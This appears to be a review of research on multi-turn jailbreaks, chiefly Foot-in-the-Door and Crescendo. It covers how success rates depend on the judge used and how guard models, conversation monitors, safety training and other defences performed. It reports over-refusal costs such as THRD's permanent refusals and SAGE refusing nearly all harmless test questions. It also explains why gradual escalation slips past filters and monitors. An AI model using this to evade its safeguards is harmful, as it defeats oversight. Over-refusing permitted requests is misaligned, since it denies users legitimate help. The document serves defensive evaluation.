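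Weng and colleagues' harmfulness scores also suggest that the judge was lenient. The final answers averaged 4.23 on a scale of 1 to 5, where 5 means that the target completely fulfilled the request, so at least 19% of them must have scored below 5. Yet the success rates in the same experiment averaged over 90%, so the judge must have passed some answers that GPT-4o scored below 5 when given the harmfulness instructions.

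A lenient judge's mistakes inflate an attack's success rate more when the attacker gets several attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly passes one failed answer in ten. If an attacker tries three times and fails each time, the judge will still credit the attack with at least one success 27% of the time, assuming that its errors are independent. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a review of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) sensibly did not treat a high success rate as stronger evidence if the judge or the number of attempts was unclear.

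Judges can also be too strict. Russinovich and colleagues found that GPT-4 sometimes judged that an answer had completed the task but did not mark it as a success because it broke safety rules. They added a second judge to correct such verdicts. Requiring three judges to agree instead makes scoring stricter, since one mistaken "no" turns a success into a failure, so the three-judge rates are better read as conservative estimates. The judges are all GPT-4o with different instructions, so they may make some of the same mistakes. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who used PyRIT to automate Crescendo, found that its model judge's verdicts did not always match their own definition of success, and they manually carried out the five attacks they studied closely.

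The comparison may also favour Crescendo. In Zhang and colleagues' version, Crescendo uses the five-point judge, the strictest of the three, to decide whether to retry a message. FITD has no such guidance. If the program ends a conversation as soon as an attack's own judge records a success, FITD might also stop at a mild answer that later steps would have made more harmful. Crescendo's use of the strictest judge also makes the size of each attack's drop a poor measure of how inflated its original score was, because an answer that passes that judge will usually pass the others too. But using the five-point judge can't be a decisive advantage by itself, because ActorBreaker also used it and finished about level with FITD under the tighter limit.

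Another concern is that Zhang and colleagues rebuilt FITD inside their own framework. They allowed five turns, whereas the original used 12 steps and worked best with 9 to 12. In Weng and colleagues' paper, the assistant model detects refusals. The rebuilt version matches stock phrases instead, so it may miss a polite or partial refusal. Still, it is probably not badly broken, because its success rates were close to the original ones when scored by FITD's own judge. It reached 93.1% on Llama-3-8B, against 93% for the original, and 86.8% on GPT-4o, against 84%.

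Zhang and colleagues' results don't rule out the possibility that the full 12-step attack produces more complete answers, which would satisfy more of the judges. But they show that FITD's published success rate depends heavily on the judge used, and they give good reason to think that Crescendo is the stronger attack when both have only a few turns.

### Results on newer models

GPT-5, from August 2025, appears to be the newest model with a published FITD result, and there seem to be none for the leading models of late 2026. FITD's success rate on GPT-5 was 71.1% by its own judge and 12.0% by all three judges, or 7.6% with the ten-exchange limit.

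Crescendo has a longer test record. In a wider test of 21 models, Zhang and colleagues ran Crescendo, X-Teaming and a combination of the two, but not FITD. With the five-point judge alone and up to 20 exchanges, Crescendo succeeded for 21.4% of requests on Claude Haiku 4.5, 30.8% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 62.9% on Gemini 3 Pro and 73.0% on Gemini 3 Flash. These rates vary so much between developers that a FITD result on one new model would be weak evidence of how well it works on the others.

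Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoFiBreak*, tested a still newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. They trained a small model to write varied multi-turn attacks, and it succeeded on 71.0% of AdvBench requests when given ten tries at each. Their comparison includes Crescendo but not FITD. Multi-turn jailbreaks therefore still worked against a strong 2026 model, at least for an attacker with several tries, but FITD's success rate against it is unknown.

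## Which defences have been tried, and how well do they work?

### Filters on messages and answers

A common safeguard is a guard model, a separate model that labels messages and answers as safe or unsafe so the service can block the unsafe ones. Weng and colleagues tested three such filters against FITD, using the JailbreakBench requests and five target models. Without a filter, the attack success rate was 92% to 98%. OpenAI's moderation tool lowered it by 3 to 8 percentage points. With Meta's Llama Guard 2 the rate was 79% to 91%, and with Llama Guard 3 it was 78% to 84%. Even the best of the three filters therefore lowered the rate by at most 20 points.

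Weng and colleagues speculate that the filters missed the attack because its requests and answers became harmful only gradually. Their judge may also have inflated the number of misses, because it counts many answers as successful attacks that stricter judges reject. A filter that lets a vague answer through hasn't necessarily made a mistake, but this test counts it as one. Weng and colleagues don't report false-alarm rates, so we don't know how often each filter blocks harmless conversations.

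In *D-Judge*, Gong, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared many more defences using a stricter judge, which scores harmfulness from 1 to 5. They ran FITD and four other multi-turn attacks against GPT-4o on 159 HarmBench requests. The table gives the success rates for FITD and Crescendo.

| Defence | What it does | FITD | Crescendo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24.1% | 81.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Labels single messages and answers | 17.0% | 71.1% |
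| Qwen3Guard | Same | 15.1% | 54.7% |
| WildGuard | Same | 13.2% | 63.5% |
| Neural Barrier Function | Tracks the whole conversation | 17.7% | 75.5% |
| Temporal Context Awareness | Tracks the whole conversation | 19.5% | 76.1% |
| Paraphrase | Rewords the user's message | 19.5% | 79.9% |
| SmoothLLM | Tries random variations of the message | 21.5% | 73.6% |
| Backtranslation | Infers a request from the answer and checks that | 17.7% | 61.2% |
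| Aligner | Corrects the answer | 14.6% | 68.6% |
| ProAct | Tries to make the attack stop early | 18.5% | 72.9% |
| D-Judge | Rewrites answers to mislead the attacker's judge | 5.0% | 12.0% |

The three guard models cut FITD's success rate by roughly 30% to 45%. That is a larger proportion than in the original test, but it amounts to only 11 to 17 requests, because FITD rarely succeeded under this judge even without a guard model. One percentage point is about one and a half requests, so most of the differences between the conventional defences are too small to rank them. A defence's result on one attack also doesn't reliably predict its result on another. WildGuard did best of the three guard models against FITD, but Qwen3Guard did best against Crescendo.

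Gong and colleagues rebuilt all five attacks, including FITD, so that each chooses its next move based on harmfulness scores. The original FITD, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, reacts to refusals instead. The change matters most for D-Judge, which works by distorting the harmfulness scores.

### Checking a request without its history

Kumarappan and Mujoo propose a defence called pretext stripping. Before the model answers, the safety system evaluates the latest request again without the earlier conversation, and refuses if the request breaks the rules on its own. They did not test this defence in *Automating Deception*, but they compared compliance with and without the conversation history, which gives an idea of how well it could work against their own fixed, five-message attack.

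If a model had to accept each request both with and without the conversation history, it would comply no more often than it does without the history. For illegal activities, this would cut GPT-4o mini's compliance from 33.5% to at most 0.7%, but GPT-5's only from 43.9% to at most 28.9%. The check would do little about offensive content, because the OpenAI models complied with most such requests even without the history. Kumarappan and Mujoo also suggest removing the justification from the message, which might help with these cases. They report no false-alarm rate for either version.

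Pretext stripping should work well against FITD because the harmful aim is explicit in the attack's last request. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4o answered far fewer forbidden requests when asked directly than under FITD, so screening the last request as strictly as a direct one could remove most of the attack's advantage. But the screening would have to cover every message, because FITD's later requests can get harmful answers before the last one is sent.

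This defence works much less well against Crescendo, because a final message that only refers back to an earlier answer contains nothing to refuse once the history is removed. Removing the history can also make a harmless question look alarming, such as "How do I kill it?" asked about a frozen computer program.

Of the defences Gong and colleagues compared, Backtranslation is the closest to pretext stripping. It reconstructs a request from the model's answer and checks whether the model would refuse that request. Because the answer usually contains the subject matter, this can work even when the user's message only refers back to earlier turns. Backtranslation lowered Crescendo's success rate from 81.8% to 61.2% and FITD's from 24.1% to 17.7%, so it helped somewhat, but most of the successful attacks still worked.

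### Monitoring the whole conversation

Conversation monitors read all the messages in a conversation to catch attacks that spread their intent over several of them. In Gong and colleagues' test, two such monitors were no better against FITD than guard models, which label messages and answers separately. FITD's success rate was 17.7% against Neural Barrier Function, which models the conversation as a changing system and tries to keep it from moving into an unsafe state. It was 19.5% against Temporal Context Awareness, which adds up risk from one turn to the next, and 13.2% to 17.0% against the guard models.

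A newer monitor did much better on a different test. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-level detector developed at the security company Zscaler. The lower level condenses each message separately into a list of numbers. The upper level compares these lists to find patterns across the conversation, and can look back at individual words for more detail. This takes less computation than having a model process the whole conversation as one long text.

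Hu and colleagues trained the detector on 98,626 conversations and tested it on 14,038 others. It caught 92.1% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.8% of the safe conversations. Claude Opus 4.7, used as a classifier for comparison, caught 78.3% and wrongly flagged 5.8%. When they replaced the upper level with a simple average of the message summaries, the detector caught only 75.6%, so comparing messages helped. The test set includes several kinds of gradual escalation, some of them synthetic, but they do not list Weng and colleagues' FITD among the sources.

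Even a false-alarm rate of 2.8% could be a problem in a large service. If one conversation in a thousand is an attack, the detector would raise about 30 false alarms for every attack it caught. The false-alarm rate might be lower in practice, because the test included harmless conversations chosen to resemble attacks, but it could be higher if a service's users differ from those in the test.

In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) tested another kind of monitor and found that the second possibility is a serious one. They adapted GradSafe, which pairs a user's message with an agreeable reply such as "Sure" and calculates how the model's parameters would need to change to make that reply more likely. The direction of this change, called the gradient, tends to be similar for different unsafe requests, so GradSafe compares each new gradient with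 a typical unsafe one.

They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the detector scores a random attack higher than a random harmless conversation. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. On Llama 3.1 8B, with 537 human-written jailbreaks, the AUC was 0.98 when the harmless conversations were synthetic but 0.76 when they came from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot use. A threshold that wrongly flagged 8.7% of the synthetic conversations flagged 90.9% of the real ones. Hu and colleagues' results are less exposed to this problem because much of their safe set is real conversations, including WildChat.

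GradSafe did worse when it scored all the user messages together (AUC 0.74) than when it scored each one separately (AUC 0.81), probably because the harmless messages diluted the signal. Even the better version caught only 51% of the attacks at a false-alarm rate of 10%. On another model, Qwen2.5-7B, no version did much better than guessing.

Sheta and colleagues also tested their monitor on 149 successful Crescendo attacks. The message-by-message version did no better than chance, and the versions that read more context ranked the attacks as less suspicious than ordinary conversations. The researchers did not test FITD, whose explicit last request might be easier to detect than Crescendo's messages. Their monitor reads only the user's messages, so it can act before the model answers. A monitor that also read the answers would have more evidence, but it could act only after the model had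 produced them.

### Training on multi-turn attacks

Developers can also train the model itself to refuse in conversations that resemble attacks, instead of adding a monitor. *Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of doing this on Qwen2.5-7B. Two of them, SafeMT and MUSE-D, are earlier methods, each from a team that had also built an attack. The third, the paper's own, takes successful attacks and removes one exchange at a time, checking whether the final answer is still harmful, to find which earlier exchanges mattered. It then trains the model to respond more safely at those points as well as at the end.

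| Training | ActorAttack | MUSE-A | TRACE | School maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2% | 51.6% | 87.8% | 86.5% |
| SafeMT | 3.1% | 9.4% | 28.3% | 81.0% |
| MUSE-D | 30.8% | 6.3% | 50.9% | 82.5% |
| He and colleagues' method | 15.7% | 1.9% | 9.4% | 84.5% |

The first three columns are success rates for multi-turn attacks, and TRACE is He and colleagues' own. All three kinds of training helped considerably, but unevenly. SafeMT and ActorAttack come from the same team, as do MUSE-D and MUSE-A, and each defence worked best against its own team's attack. FITD was not in the comparison, so it is unclear how far any of this protection would extend to it.

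SafeMT lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by only 2 to 5.5 points and hardly changed accuracy on a broad test of knowledge. But these tests don't measure needless refusals, so a model could keep its scores while refusing many harmless questions on sensitive subjects. SafeMT also made the model slightly more vulnerable to one set of single-message attacks, whose success rate rose from 36.4% to 41.8%.

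A related defence, "circuit breaker" training, disrupts the internal representations that lead to harmful answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that 54.2% of automated Crescendo attacks still succeeded against a version of Llama-3-8B trained this way, though the model they used to judge success was sometimes unreliable. They did not test FITD against the trained model.

### Intervening during the conversation

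Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, built a defence that needs no training and combines several of these ideas. At each turn, one module scores the risk of the current message from 1 to 5. Another reads the conversation for signs of a developing attack, and a third checks whether the model's last answer could help someone do harm. THRD combines them as follows:

risk = R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) × H

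R is the score for the current message, and H is a penalty based on warnings from the other two modules. H counts in full when the current message looks harmless (R = 1) and not at all when it has the maximum score (R = 5). THRD adds a further penalty if the risk has not fallen over three turns. The model answers normally if the total is at most 2, answers under safety constraints if it is between 2 and 3.5, and refuses if it is above 3.5. After one such refusal, THRD refuses everything else in the conversation.

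Ma and colleagues tested THRD on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B against X-Teaming and Tempest, an attack that explores many possible conversations at once. THRD cut success rates from 73–100% to 0.2–4.0%, but it was not tested against FITD. Removing the module that reads the history raised X-Teaming's success rate on Llama-3-8B from 1.6% to 26.1%, so the earlier messages were useful. Their order mattered little, since shuffling the history raised Tempest's success rate by at most 0.6 percentage points. THRD therefore seems to rely more on what the earlier messages contain than on recognising a gradual escalation.

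They measured needless refusals with XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. Refusals rose by 2.8 points on both models, to 12.4% on Qwen and 18.8% on Llama. For comparison, they also tested SAGE, a defence for single messages. SAGE held X-Teaming's success rate to about 20% on Llama, but it refused 99.6% of the harmless questions.

XSTest consists of separate questions, so it doesn't measure how THRD's permanent refusals affect whole conversations. If THRD wrongly refused 1% of harmless messages, it would cut off about 18% of 20-message conversations, assuming independent errors. It also adds 15 to 22 seconds to each turn on the hardware that Ma and colleagues used. These drawbacks might be acceptable in a high-security setting, but they would be hard to justify in a general chatbot.

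D-Judge distorts the judge's scores that many automated attacks use to decide what to ask next. Before each answer leaves the service, D-Judge rewords it to seem more harmful to a judge while keeping its meaning. A separate check compares the two versions and rejects rewrites that change the meaning. The inflated scores may lead the attacking program to stop too early or build on an answer that brought it no closer to its goal.

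D-Judge had the best results in Gong and colleagues' comparison, cutting the success rate of their score-guided version of FITD from 24.1% to 5.0%. The published attack doesn't rely on such scores, so D-Judge has much less to disrupt. Gong and colleagues limit their claims to attacks that refine their messages using feedback from the defended system. Part of the benefit comes from attacks stopping early. In a test on X-Teaming without early stopping, D-Judge reduced the success rate from 73.0% to 30.8%, while the rate with D-Judge was 17.0% in the main test.

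D-Judge doesn't refuse anything, so it has no false-alarm rate in the usual sense, but it slows answers and may make them worse. On MT-Bench, which uses a model to grade conversations out of 10, the average fell from 8.99 to 8.34, although this may overstate the loss in quality because D-Judge also affects how models grade answers. Scores for following precise instructions barely changed. The rewriting model takes 5.4 milliseconds per token (a word or part of a word), and an ordinary exchange needs 1.5 rewrites on average. Because D-Judge preserves the meaning of answers, any harmful answer the target produces still reaches the attacker.

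### Safeguards in products and testing tools

A service can use several of these defences together. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested combinations drawn from 15 defences against attacks selected from a set of 19. No single defence was best everywhere, but some combinations gave substantial protection with little loss of quality. All of the attacks used a single message, so the study supports combining defences in general but doesn't show which ones would stop FITD.

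Tests on commercial models can include safeguards that the developer has already added. In Kumarappan and Mujoo's experiment, which did not use Weng and colleagues' FITD, Google's interface to Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes blocked a request before the model wrote anything. Kumarappan and Mujoo counted these blocks together with ordinary refusals, so their figures don't show how much of Gemini's strong resistance came from the filter and how much from the model's training.

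Developers can test their own systems for FITD with garak, an open-source scanner for weaknesses in language models. Its FITD test, based on Weng and colleagues' paper, is off by default, so a standard scan doesn't include it. The test's default limit is ten calls per conversation, while the published attack averaged 16, so a model that passes may still be vulnerable to the full attack.
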